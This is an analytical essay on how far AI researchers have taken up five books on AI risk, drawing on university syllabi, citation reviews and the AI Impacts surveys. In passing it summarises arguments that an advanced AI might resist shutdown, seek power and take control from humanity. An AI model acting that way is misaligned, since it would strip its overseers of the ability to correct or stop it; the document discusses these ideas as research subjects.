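Many students learn about alignment in reading groups, which carry no university credit. One widely copied curriculum came from a Cambridge group in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List* adapts it, with readings up to about 2021. Participants had to read Bostrom's 2012 paper on the motives of a superintelligent machine rather than his book *Superintelligence*. They learned about Russell's ideas from a summary of research on assistance games, and could also read a newsletter's summary of *Human Compatible*.

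Richard Ngo compiled the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, and in the 2022 version he replaced Bostrom's 2012 paper "The superintelligent will" with chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*, a chapter with the same main title. He made it a core reading in the second week, to explain instrumental convergence, and allowed 25 minutes for it out of 90 for that week's core readings. The other three were recent work on how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals, and two of them included examples from trained systems. Ngo also asked participants whether Bostrom had missed any instrumental goals, and suggested a paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues that states the argument mathematically. No other core reading in the first six weeks comes from any of the five books.

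The student group MIT AI Alignment has since dropped outside reading from its course. The summer version of *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) has no work between meetings, and its outline names no books. It still covers instrumental convergence, in a week on threats that also includes bioterrorism and cyberwarfare. The group also revises the curriculum quickly. The spring version didn't mention evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, but the summer version does. A book from 2014 can still explain why a machine might resist shutdown, but it can't help with newer topics like this one.

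### The courses compared

In the table, "none named" means the public course page mentions none of the five books. A reading list that only enrolled students can see may still include one.

| Course | Subject and year | Which of the five, and how much | Status | What else students read or did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeChant, Columbia | Computer science, 2018 | *Superintelligence*, whole | Required | Critics of Bostrom's view; later, technical papers |
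| Sadigh, Stanford | Computer science, 2018 | None named | – | Weekly talks |
| Brown, Utah | Computing, 2022 and 2023 | None named | – | Papers, textbook chapters on decisions, programming |
| Stanford University, CS120 | Computer science, 2024 | None named | – | Mainly technical papers |
| Stanford University, MS&E 338 | Management science and engineering, undated | None named | – | Course notes and four papers |
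| Henderson, Princeton | Computer science, 2025 | None named | – | Debates about recent papers |
| Niekum, Massachusetts | Computer science, 2026 | None named | – | Critiques of readings, programming |
| Dorst, Florida | Philosophy, 2021 | *Superintelligence*, 14 of 15 chapters | Required | Philosophy of mind, intelligence testing |
| Taciuch, George Mason | Honours, 2023 | *Superintelligence*, whole | Required | ChatGPT, autonomous weapons, consciousness |
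| *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, Queens College | Philosophy, 2023 | Extracts from *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and *Human Compatible* | Required | Articles, videos, the Russell and Norvig textbook |
| Vogt, Columbia | Philosophy, 2024 | None named | – | Moral philosophy, papers on AI |
| MIT, *Safeguarding the Future* | Interdisciplinary, 2024 | *Human Compatible*, whole | Optional | Posts and articles |
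| Open Casebook | Law, undated | None; a review of *Human Compatible* | Optional | Papers, reports and posts |
| *Technical AI Safety Reading List* | Reading group, about 2021 | None; a summary of *Human Compatible* | Optional | Bostrom's 2012 paper, posts |
| Ngo | Reading group, 2022 | *Superintelligence*, chapter 7 | Required | Posts and papers on machine learning |
| MIT AI Alignment | Reading group, 2026 | None named | – | Discussion only |

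One of the seven technical courses required at least one of the five books, compared with three of the six courses in philosophy, law and other subjects. This difference is in the expected direction, but 13 courses are too few to estimate its size across universities. There were also exceptions, since DeChant taught the whole of *Superintelligence* to computer scientists and Vogt taught alignment to philosophers without it. The skills lecturers wanted to teach seem to explain their choice of books at least as well as their departments do.

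*Superintelligence* is by far the most common of the five. *Human Compatible* is required in one course and optional in another, and *The Precipice* appears once. None of the lists includes *Life 3.0* or *The Alignment Problem*. The second omission is a little surprising, since the book describes the research that the technical courses teach, but lecturers who can assign the original papers have little need for a journalist's account of them.

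It is harder to tell whether papers on language models displaced the books. Displacement could explain why none of the dated courses from 2024 onwards requires any of the five, but most of those courses are technical, and Brown was already teaching a technical course without any of the books before ChatGPT's release. Two of the three philosophy and honours courses that required a book ran after that release. The best evidence would come from a lecturer who assigned one of the books before 2022 and later taught the same course again. Brown's is the only university course here with two dated versions, and the earlier version assigned none of the books. At Princeton, the new papers mostly compete with older papers for space on the reading list.

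The technical reading lists still cover plenty of the books' subject matter. DeChant, Brown, Henderson and the instructors of *Aligning Superintelligence* all used the 2016 paper on assistance games. Their students learned Russell's proposed solution from that paper and not from *Human Compatible*, so these courses can't count as uptake of the book.

### How far syllabi can be trusted

Few universities taught alignment at all. The instructor of the winter 2024 course believed it was only the fifth time anyone had taught alignment as a regular course at a major university, and three of the other four courses had started within the previous six months. The count depends on what qualifies, since Brown alone had taught *Human-AI Alignment* twice by then, and the Columbia and Stanford courses of 2018 covered some of the same material. But even twice as many courses would be very few, more than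 three years after the last of the five books came out. The new courses of late 2023 also started much closer to the release of ChatGPT than to the publication of any of the books.

Open Syllabus, a non-profit organisation that collects syllabi mainly by crawling public university websites, has a much larger sample. Its *Dataset Documentation* reports 32.9 million syllabi from about 11,000 institutions, with about three quarters from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. The documentation has no figures for the five books, and a count from the database's search tool would be hard to interpret. Open Syllabus counts a title once per syllabus, even if it is only a suggested reading, so Dorst's eight weeks on *Superintelligence* and MIT's optional listing of *Human Compatible* would each add one to the book's total. The database also has no class sizes, so a seminar counts as much as an online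 course with thousands of students.

Open Syllabus, which estimates that it covers around 6% of the US curriculum, is especially likely to miss rare types of course entirely. If each of the first five alignment courses had a 6% chance of being in the collection, there would be a 73% chance (0.94⁵) that it contained none of them. We could therefore learn little about alignment courses from a low count, but a count could still show how often lecturers in larger subjects, such as introductory philosophy, assign the books.

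Public syllabi are also a biased sample. Lecturers who post a full reading list may differ from those who keep it on a private teaching site. Stanford, for example, shares the detailed schedule and assignments for *Aligning Superintelligence* only with enrolled students. Universities also take old pages down. All the university courses in the table are American, so the table doesn't cover what lecturers in Europe or China assign.

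Students don't always do the assigned reading. Dorst set regular quizzes to reward students for studying the chapters. Niekum lets students use generative AI for everything except short in-class quizzes, which check that they have done the reading and homework without relying too much on AI. An optional book listed alongside six required articles presumably gets fewer readers than the articles do.

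Lecturers who design a course on AI safety are more likely than their colleagues to already think the subject is important. The Queens College instructor planned to recommend the AGI Safety Fundamentals course near the end of term, and hoped that some students would consider a career in safety research. Readers who commented on the LessWrong copy of *I designed an AI safety course for a philosophy department* disagreed about how much room to give critics. One wanted to choose the best arguments on every side, regardless of how famous their authors were. Another thought that even unreasonable criticisms belonged on the reading list if they were typical of the debate, and mentioned Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses the danger. A syllabus from such a course shows what a convinced lecturer finds useful for teaching, but not what convinced the lecturer, and it doesn't represent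 the many AI lecturers who never teach the subject.

Syllabi can also miss some of the books' readers. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, who wrote up notes from a technical Harvard course on AI safety, each explained why they had enrolled. *The Alignment Problem* was not on the reading list, but one of them had enrolled partly because they had read it over the summer and become interested in how current research was dealing with the problem.

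## Who cites the books, and for what

Citations cover more AI researchers than safety courses do, because nearly all researchers publish papers and most never teach such a course. The most useful figure comes from a review of research on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) found that about 25% of the 172 papers they analysed, or roughly 43, cited Bostrom.

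### One value alignment paper in four

McKinlay and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for English-language computer science papers up to November 2023 and found 734. They kept the 128 that defined value alignment in some way and also discussed the difficulty of getting people and machines to behave in aligned ways. They then checked 75 works from the bibliographies of those papers and added 44. One person coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 papers, labelling each passage by subject, and then coded 85 of the papers in full.

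One would expect papers on value alignment to cite Bostrom more than other AI papers do, so the 25% can't represent AI research as a whole. The 44 added papers make the figure even harder to interpret, because McKinlay and colleagues chose some of them for being highly cited within the set, and such papers may have unusual reference lists. The share among the other 128 could range from close to zero, if nearly all of the 44 cited Bostrom, to about 34%, if none did. Neither extreme is likely, and since the data are public, anyone could check the actual share.

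"Computer science" is also a broader label than it sounds, and some of the 43 papers are probably by philosophers. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) list their search terms in the preprint of the same review. One search, for virtue ethics and the social contract, supplied 31 of the papers. Many of the works they discuss come from journals such as *AI & Society*, *Minds and Machines* and *Ethics and Information Technology*, where philosophers publish alongside engineers.

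Some of the 43 papers may not have cited *Superintelligence*. McKinlay and colleagues write only that the papers cited Bostrom. They probably meant the book, since they give the figure while discussing fears of superintelligence and list no other work of his in their references. But some papers could have cited his 2012 article on the orthogonality thesis instead. The 25% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these papers that cited the book.

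A technical paper, the 2016 work on assistance games by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, has at least as large a role in the same review. McKinlay and colleagues remark on its prominence throughout the papers they analysed, but they give no percentage, so nobody can rank it against Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They think it is the likely source of one common definition of value alignment, which is matching a machine's objective function to a person's. They mention *Superintelligence* only as a reason for caring about the problem, and add that superintelligence is not "fully, or even largely representative" of it. They also found frequent citations of *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's 2008 book on machine ethics, which came out six years before Bostrom's.

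McKinlay and colleagues date the start of serious publishing on value alignment to around 2015, the year after *Superintelligence*. The book could explain that timing, but so could deep learning or the first grants for safety research. Their search ended just before what they call an "explosion of interest" in aligning language models, so the 25% applies to an earlier, smaller field.

### Philosophy and computer science

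PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists 308 citations of *Superintelligence*, compared with 122 for David Chalmers's 2010 article on the singularity and 56 for Iason Gabriel's 2020 article on AI and values, a standard reference on alignment in philosophy. Bostrom's own 2012 article, which contains both the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, has 43. Philosophers evidently cite the book for these ideas about seven times as often as the article, even though the article is shorter and came first.

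These counts mostly leave out computer scientists. PhilArchive lists only 24 citations of a well-known computational linguistics paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, far fewer than it has received in its own field. The 308 can't be compared with McKinlay and colleagues' 25%, both because of this gap and because the 308 is a total, while the 25% is a share of a small, hand-picked set.

No published study appears to break down the citations of the five books by discipline, so citations from computer science cannot yet be properly compared with those from philosophy, law, business and the social sciences. Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex all count citations across disciplines, but a total alone would not show which disciplines the citations came from.

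*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) provides a baseline for how often AI researchers look outside their own field. It traces AI's references from 1950 onwards using the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers and the links between them. Early AI researchers referred strongly to philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science. In a summary of the work, Frank and colleagues also describe a diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science. Given this trend, it is striking to find a philosopher's name in a quarter of any set of computer science papers, even a favourable one.

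Frank and colleagues found that social scientists' references to AI research, in turn, have not kept up with the growing number of AI papers. They suggest that AI researchers' preference for specialist conferences over journals and the growing role of industry make the research harder for outsiders to follow. A sociologist or lawyer who doesn't read conference papers may well cite *Superintelligence* or *Human Compatible* instead. If so, a high citation count in those disciplines would partly reflect how little AI research their members read, and would be poor evidence that AI researchers had taken up the books.

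Alignment researchers seem to share the habits of the wider field. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, they "seldom" consult the disciplines that have long studied human values. McKinlay and colleagues found a more mixed literature, with contributions from philosophy, psychology, economics and law, but that may be because they searched for papers on virtue ethics and the social contract.

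### Safety and ethics researchers at the same conferences

People who study the harms of AI fall into two loose groups. Safety researchers have good reason to cite the five books because they worry about systems that escape human control. Ethics researchers have little reason to, since they work on bias, accountability and the harms AI already causes. Some of them argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now, so they might cite Bostrom only to disagree.

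Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the gap between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues in machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and had a language model check each paper that matched. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

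Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same group. Roytburg and Miller also found that chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs with one person from each group, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if they had assigned the labels at random.

The 83.1% figure overstates the split between safety and ethics researchers. Just over half of the authors in the network, 2,328 of 4,564, had matched keywords from both lists across their work, though fewer than a tenth of the papers had. Many people apparently write about safety and ethics in separate papers. Still, if researchers pick up books from their collaborators, the five books would spread more easily among safety researchers than from them to ethics researchers.

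Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship because they regard citations as a noisy and imperfect signal of how researchers receive a work. Their map therefore can't show who cites Bostrom, but it does help estimate how large a share of AI papers might. If a quarter of their 2,874 safety papers cited him, that would be about 720 papers, or 0.7% of everything at the twelve venues. A quarter is a generous assumption, since many safety papers have little to do with value alignment. A book can therefore be a standard reference among safety researchers and still be cited in very few AI papers overall.

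### What the citations do

A paper may base its whole argument on a book or cite it only in passing in the opening paragraph. One rough test is to ask what the paper would lose without the citation.

Roytburg and Miller would lose very little by dropping *Superintelligence*, since none of the numbers in their analysis depend on it. They cite it in a short history of AI safety, which they trace to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". They write that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 technical agenda paper, then turned these philosophical concerns into research problems. They cite Bostrom's book again for the view, common in effective altruism, that reducing existential risk is a moral priority, although Ord's *The Precipice* would have been the more obvious source.

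In the first sentence of their review, McKinlay and colleagues cite page 137 of Russell's *Human Compatible* for the broad meaning of value alignment. They then complain that researchers define the term too loosely, and by the end they have replaced Russell's definition with a longer one of their own.

Newer papers can take their definition of alignment from sources other than the books. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that governments and companies can use alignment methods for censorship. They write as members of "the alignment community", but they take their definition of alignment from a 2025 survey by Ji and colleagues and cite none of the five books in their introduction or their account of the problem. They treat alignment as a set of techniques for training and filtering language models, and the books came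 out before most of those techniques were widely used.

The argument in *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) depends more on its citations. The paper sets out a dilemma about AI that surpasses people at all intellectual work. If the AI's goals differ from its designers' goals, it may take control from humanity. If it reliably does what people tell it to, whoever controls it may use it to dominate everyone else. The first half of the dilemma rests on instrumental convergence, for which the paper cites Omohundro, Bostrom's 2012 article and *Superintelligence*. It also cites Bostrom and Russell for the premise that a sufficiently intelligent system could overpower humanity if it wanted to.

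Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend instrumental convergence against Nathaniel Sharadin, who has objected that extreme power may serve a goal no better than a moderate amount, and that seizing it has downsides. They reply that those downsides would be small for a system far superior to people. They add that more resources can nearly always serve an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure, unlike a limited goal, such as having fun tonight. They would need other grounds for the first half of their dilemma if they gave up instrumental convergence, but they could cite Omohundro and the 2012 article for it instead of *Superintelligence*.

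Other philosophers cite the book to attack it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself far beyond human ability depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Bostrom's defence of it in *Superintelligence* and Chalmers's defence both fail. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for existential risk relies on two different notions of intelligence. In their view, the claim that people would lose control of a superintelligent machine needs a broad notion of general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis needs a narrower notion of skill at reaching a given goal. If they are right, nobody can combine the two claims into a single argument for existential risk.

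These examples are too few to show how common each use is, but they suggest that philosophers argue with the books at length, while computer scientists tend to cite them for history, motivation or a definition. None of the computer science papers here takes a method or technical result from any of the five books, which is unsurprising because the books are for general readers. This limits what even a very high citation count in computer science could prove.

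### Why the totals mislead

Records of *Superintelligence* differ on its date, its publisher and Bostrom's role. PhilArchive lists Bostrom as the book's editor and dates it to 2003, eleven years too early. The Social Science Research Council's citation library dates it to 2016, and a machine learning bibliography lists it under 2014, in a miscellaneous category. McKinlay and colleagues cite it as a 2017 book from Dunod, a French publisher. Software that matches references by title, year and publisher could split the book into several records, each with only part of its citations. The PhilArchive record may also have picked up citations of Bostrom's paperclip paper, which dates from 2003.

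Misspellings cause smaller losses. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung refer to *Human Compatible* correctly in one place and as "Russel 2019" in another. Duplicates raise the count. McKinlay and colleagues' review exists as a 2025 preprint and a 2026 journal article, and a service that fails to link the two will count its citations of Bostrom and Russell twice.

A citation total also combines very different kinds of work. Brundage's 2015 review of *Superintelligence* and Thorstad's attack on the book each count as one citation, though neither is an example of an AI researcher using it in research.

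Conference databases probably undercount books, because a book often appears only in reference lists, where it is easier to miss than a conference paper with its own record. The databases also miss some of the citing papers. McKinlay and colleagues acknowledge that Scopus leaves out most workshops and many computer science conferences, and researchers often try out unusual topics at workshops first.

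Researchers can also use an idea without citing anyone. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "instrumental goals", "oracle AI" and "tool AI". Bostrom discusses all of these in *Superintelligence*, although he did not originate them all. As such terms become common, fewer people feel the need to cite a source, so a book's citations may fall while its vocabulary spreads.

### How to make a breakdown by discipline

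Someone could produce much better figures in a few weeks. OpenAlex would be the natural place to start, because its records are free to download and it assigns each work to a subject.

1. Find every record of each of the five books, including paperbacks, translations and misspelt entries, and merge them.
2. Collect the works that cite each book, and link preprints to their published versions.
3. Sort the citing works by where they appeared and by their authors' departments. Subject labels alone would count an ethics article in *AI & Society* as computer science.
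4. Divide by the number of papers each discipline published that year, to allow for the growth of AI research.
5. Do the same for some comparison works, such as Omohundro's 2008 paper, Bostrom's 2012 article and the 2016 paper on assistance games.
6. Draw a random sample of the citing works, read the sentences around each citation, and record whether the author uses the book as motivation, definition, premise or target.

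The last step would take most of the time, but the sample could be fairly small. If a quarter of 200 sampled citing papers used the book as a premise, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. Ideally, two people would classify each citation independently, because whether a sentence uses the book as motivation or as a premise is often a matter of judgement.

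## Surveys asking AI researchers about the value-misalignment argument

Surveys can reach AI researchers who have never taught a safety course or cited Bostrom. The organisers of the AI Impacts surveys, the longest series, showed authors at leading venues the same version of the value-misalignment argument in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2022, 58% of respondents said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, up from 39% in 2016. Only 27% thought working on the problem was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

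Other polls asked when advanced AI would arrive or how well things would turn out, not whether researchers accepted the value-misalignment argument. A researcher can accept or reject the argument whether they expect superintelligence soon or in a century.

### Polls from before *Superintelligence*

Some AI researchers took the danger seriously decades before any of the books were published. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. He asked them about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. Of those who answered that question, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

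Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recount Michie's poll and report one of their own. They ran it in 2012 and 2013 and published a short version in 2014. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to assign probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

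| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 31% |

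Müller and Bostrom summarised this as a chance of about one in three that things go badly. That figure depends heavily on who replied. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who want the field to return to building machines with broad human-like abilities, gave 42% of the answers. The two groups closest to mainstream technical AI put the chance at about one in five.

The invitation to the most-cited authors said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Researchers who thought the subject silly had good reason to ignore the invitation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses. They compared only the dates given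 in these responses with those in the rest, and concluded that three responses were too few for a confident judgement.

The poll was taken before *Superintelligence* came out, so it can't show any effect of the book, but it is useful as a baseline. The 29 highly cited researchers who replied gave an average probability of 8% to an existential catastrophe. The question didn't ask what would cause the catastrophe, so an answer could reflect fear of war or tyranny as easily as fear of a misaligned machine.

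### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The question named Bostrom and his book, quoted his definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the 80 replies, a response rate of 41%:

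- none chose the next 10 years
- 7.5% chose the next 10 to 25 years
- 67.5% chose more than 25 years
- 25% chose never

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline denying that experts see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

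Dafoe and Russell's main objection was that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about a threat. He had treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that the fellows were unworried. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that, by that reasoning, nobody should worry about climate change. Bostrom had written in the book that his argument did not assume an imminent breakthrough, and he thought the dates in his own surveys tended to be too early. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

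They were right about the inference, but their counter-evidence was thin. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited authors, in which more than half the respondents gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Since 29 people responded, "more than half" could mean as few as 15.

Etzioni replied that both sides agreed that data was needed and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

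### Russell's argument as a survey question

A few weeks after Etzioni's poll, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers about the argument itself. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) describes the survey, which Dafoe helped organise. The survey went to researchers who had papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) responded.

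The text they used comes from a comment on the website Edge, not from any of the five books. The comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), is dated 14 November 2014. Russell was one of 18 people who responded there to *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He wrote the comment a few months after *Superintelligence* came out and five years before *Human Compatible*.

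AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the excerpt shown to respondents. In it, Russell says the concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He defines quality as how well the expected results score on the machine's utility function. He then summarizes the value-misalignment argument and instrumental convergence.

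Russell supports the value-misalignment argument by observing that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often set the others to extreme values. Suppose that scheduling software divides a driver's day between hours of driving, *d*, and hours of rest, *r*, and that its objective counts only parcels delivered, which increase with *d*. Here *n* is 2 and *k* is 1. Since *d* + *r* = 24, each hour of rest leaves one less for driving, so the schedule that maximises deliveries has *d* = 24 and *r* = 0. The word "often" is needed because some variables, such as the colour of the van, don't compete with the objective, so optimising it needn't push them to extremes. Russell compares the problem to that of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

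Respondents then said whether the argument points at an important problem. They also compared it with other problems in AI, judging how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is.

Respondents had to give a single answer to the excerpt's two arguments, even if they accepted one and doubted the other. The excerpt also leaves out extinction, sudden takeoff and any date, so someone could call the problem very important while thinking only of a recommendation system that maximises clicks, and regard Bostrom's scenarios as fantasy. The blog post *SSC Journal Club* described the excerpt as "basically the standard Bostrom/Yudkowsky argument". That is a fair description of its logic, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky both describe worse consequences than the excerpt does.

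### The 2016 answers

The table shows the answers from all three AI Impacts surveys. The 2016 figures come from the 2017 preprint of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the 2022 figures from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which gives the other 2023 shares only in charts.

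| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | – |
| | Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | – |
| | Moderately important | 31% | 24% | – |
| | Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| | Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Value of working on it today | Much less than other problems | 22% | 10% | – |
| | Less | 41% | 30% | – |
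| | The same | 28% | 33% | – |
| | More | 7% | 19% | – |
| | Much more | 1.4% | 8% | – |
| Difficulty | Much easier than other problems | 7% | 5% | – |
| | Easier | 19% | 9% | – |
| | The same | 42% | 29% | – |
| | Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| | Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |

In the 2016 survey, 70% of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important, but only 5% put it among the most important in the field. About 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems. AI Impacts nevertheless reported "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". The premises did have support, but if the conclusions include the claim that more researchers should work on this problem now rather than on others, most respondents rejected that claim.

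### Two surveys with other wording

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which 296 researchers who had presented at the same two conferences gave forecasts. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 of the 2,652 people contacted took part in the survey as a whole. The median respondent gave a 2% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction. The median in the 2016 survey was 5%. AI Impacts warns against comparing the two directly, because Zhang and colleagues changed many of the questions, including the definition of human-level AI.

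In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, where much of the research on language models appears. They wanted to reach 6,323 people, but only 327, about 5%, replied. The survey asked whether AI systems' decisions could plausibly lead to a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

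The question is both broader and stricter than the one about Russell's argument. Respondents could agree because an automated weapons system might malfunction, without thinking about misaligned goals. But they also had to find a catastrophe of a particular scale by 2100 plausible, which Russell's excerpt doesn't mention. The two results are therefore compatible. Many researchers seem willing to call the problem important while thinking a disaster of that size implausible, although no one has surveyed the same people on both questions.

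### Important, but not more valuable to work on

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people, roughly half of the researchers who published at the two conferences in 2021. It received 738 responses (17%) between June and August, before ChatGPT came out. Only 18% said the problem was not real or not important, down from 30% in 2016, but 40% still thought it less valuable to work on than other problems, and 27% thought it more valuable. Grace and colleagues found the same combination of views in 2023.

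These answers may be consistent. The question is about the value of working on the problem *today*, and respondents in 2022 on average gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task within 37 years. A researcher might reasonably leave the problem to later researchers who will know what such machines look like. Russell would reply that the work may also take decades.

Difficulty is another possible reason. In 2022, 57% of respondents thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI. Even an important problem can be a poor choice for an individual researcher if a year's work on it usually achieves nothing, especially for a doctoral student who needs publications.

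Respondents to the 2023 survey rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The scenario closest to the books' argument, in which a powerful AI causes a catastrophe because its goals were not set right, ranked seventh by extreme concern, below inequality and biased hiring.

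Respondents were much keener on safety research in general. The share who wanted society to prioritise it more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% or 69% in 2022, depending on rounding, and 70% in 2023. But the survey's definition of safety research covers anything aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, including work on making models easier to interpret, formal verification and policy research. Someone could want more of all these without being interested in the alignment of superintelligent machines. Respondents were also comparing the priority they wanted with the current one. Safety research grew between 2016 and 2022, so "more" meant a higher level in 2022 than in 2016.

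Agreeing with Russell's excerpt also doesn't mean sympathizing with people who worry about AI. In 2022, 59% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research, as did 55% in 2023. In 2016, AI Impacts asked what the main misunderstandings were, and 74 people described some. The most common complaint, from 13 people, was that the public underestimates how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Another 11 mentioned the idea that AI will control or fight us, and seven blamed fiction.

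### The rise after 2016

Agreement may have grown because the books persuaded people, since four of the five came out between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. But in the same period GPT-3 came out, alignment researchers published hundreds of papers, and funders paid for more of their work, which could also explain the growth.

The surveys help rule out two explanations for the rise in how important respondents considered the problem. ChatGPT can't have caused it, since the 2022 survey closed almost four months before its release. Respondents also hadn't come to expect human-level AI much sooner. Grace and colleagues put the forecast date for an even chance of it at 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey.

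Some parts of the books' case gained more support than others. Both surveys also described an argument that AI doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The share of respondents who thought this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct rose from 29% to 33%, while the share who rated Russell's problem at least very important rose from 39% to 58%. This kind of rapid takeoff is the premise most closely associated with *Superintelligence*. If Bostrom's book had been the main influence, one might expect the idea to have spread more, though readers could have accepted the book's general warning without accepting rapid takeoff.

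Many of the 2022 respondents were also new to the field. The 2016 survey went to 1,634 people, and a similar list for 2022 would have had over 8,000 names. Agreement could have grown without any researcher changing their mind if newcomers were already more concerned than their seniors. AI Impacts tried to address this by inviting earlier respondents to answer again, to compare the same people over time. Its main report on the 2022 survey gives no separate results for them.

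### The fall in the top answer in 2023

In October 2023 the organisers wrote to authors from six venues instead of two, and 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those they reached. The share who put Russell's problem among the most important in the field fell from 21% to 13%, but the share calling it very important rose from 37% to 41%. The combined share therefore fell only from 58% to 54%.

The fall of 8 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Each safety question went to a random part of the sample, and the one about research priority had 263 answers in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023, which gives the fall a margin of error of about 5 points.

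The wider sample is a more plausible cause, because authors at the four added venues might care less about the problem. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two conferences, 58% of the total, had very similar opinions to the rest. But their published comparison covers only forecast dates for human-level AI, folding laundry and winning at poker, and leaves out Russell's argument. Their anonymised data are public, so anyone could compare the two groups' answers about it.

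Respondents who quit partway may also have affected the results. Only 73% finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023. The safety questions came near the end in 2016. If they did in 2022 too, the people who reached them may have been unusually interested in safety.

Researchers' opinions may also have changed. Over the same period, the average probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The sample problems affect these figures as well, so they are not independent confirmation. But the fall is hard to explain if publicity alone drives concern. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out, prominent researchers signed two widely reported letters about AI's dangers, and the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years closer, all of which should have made more researchers worried.

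### Low response rates

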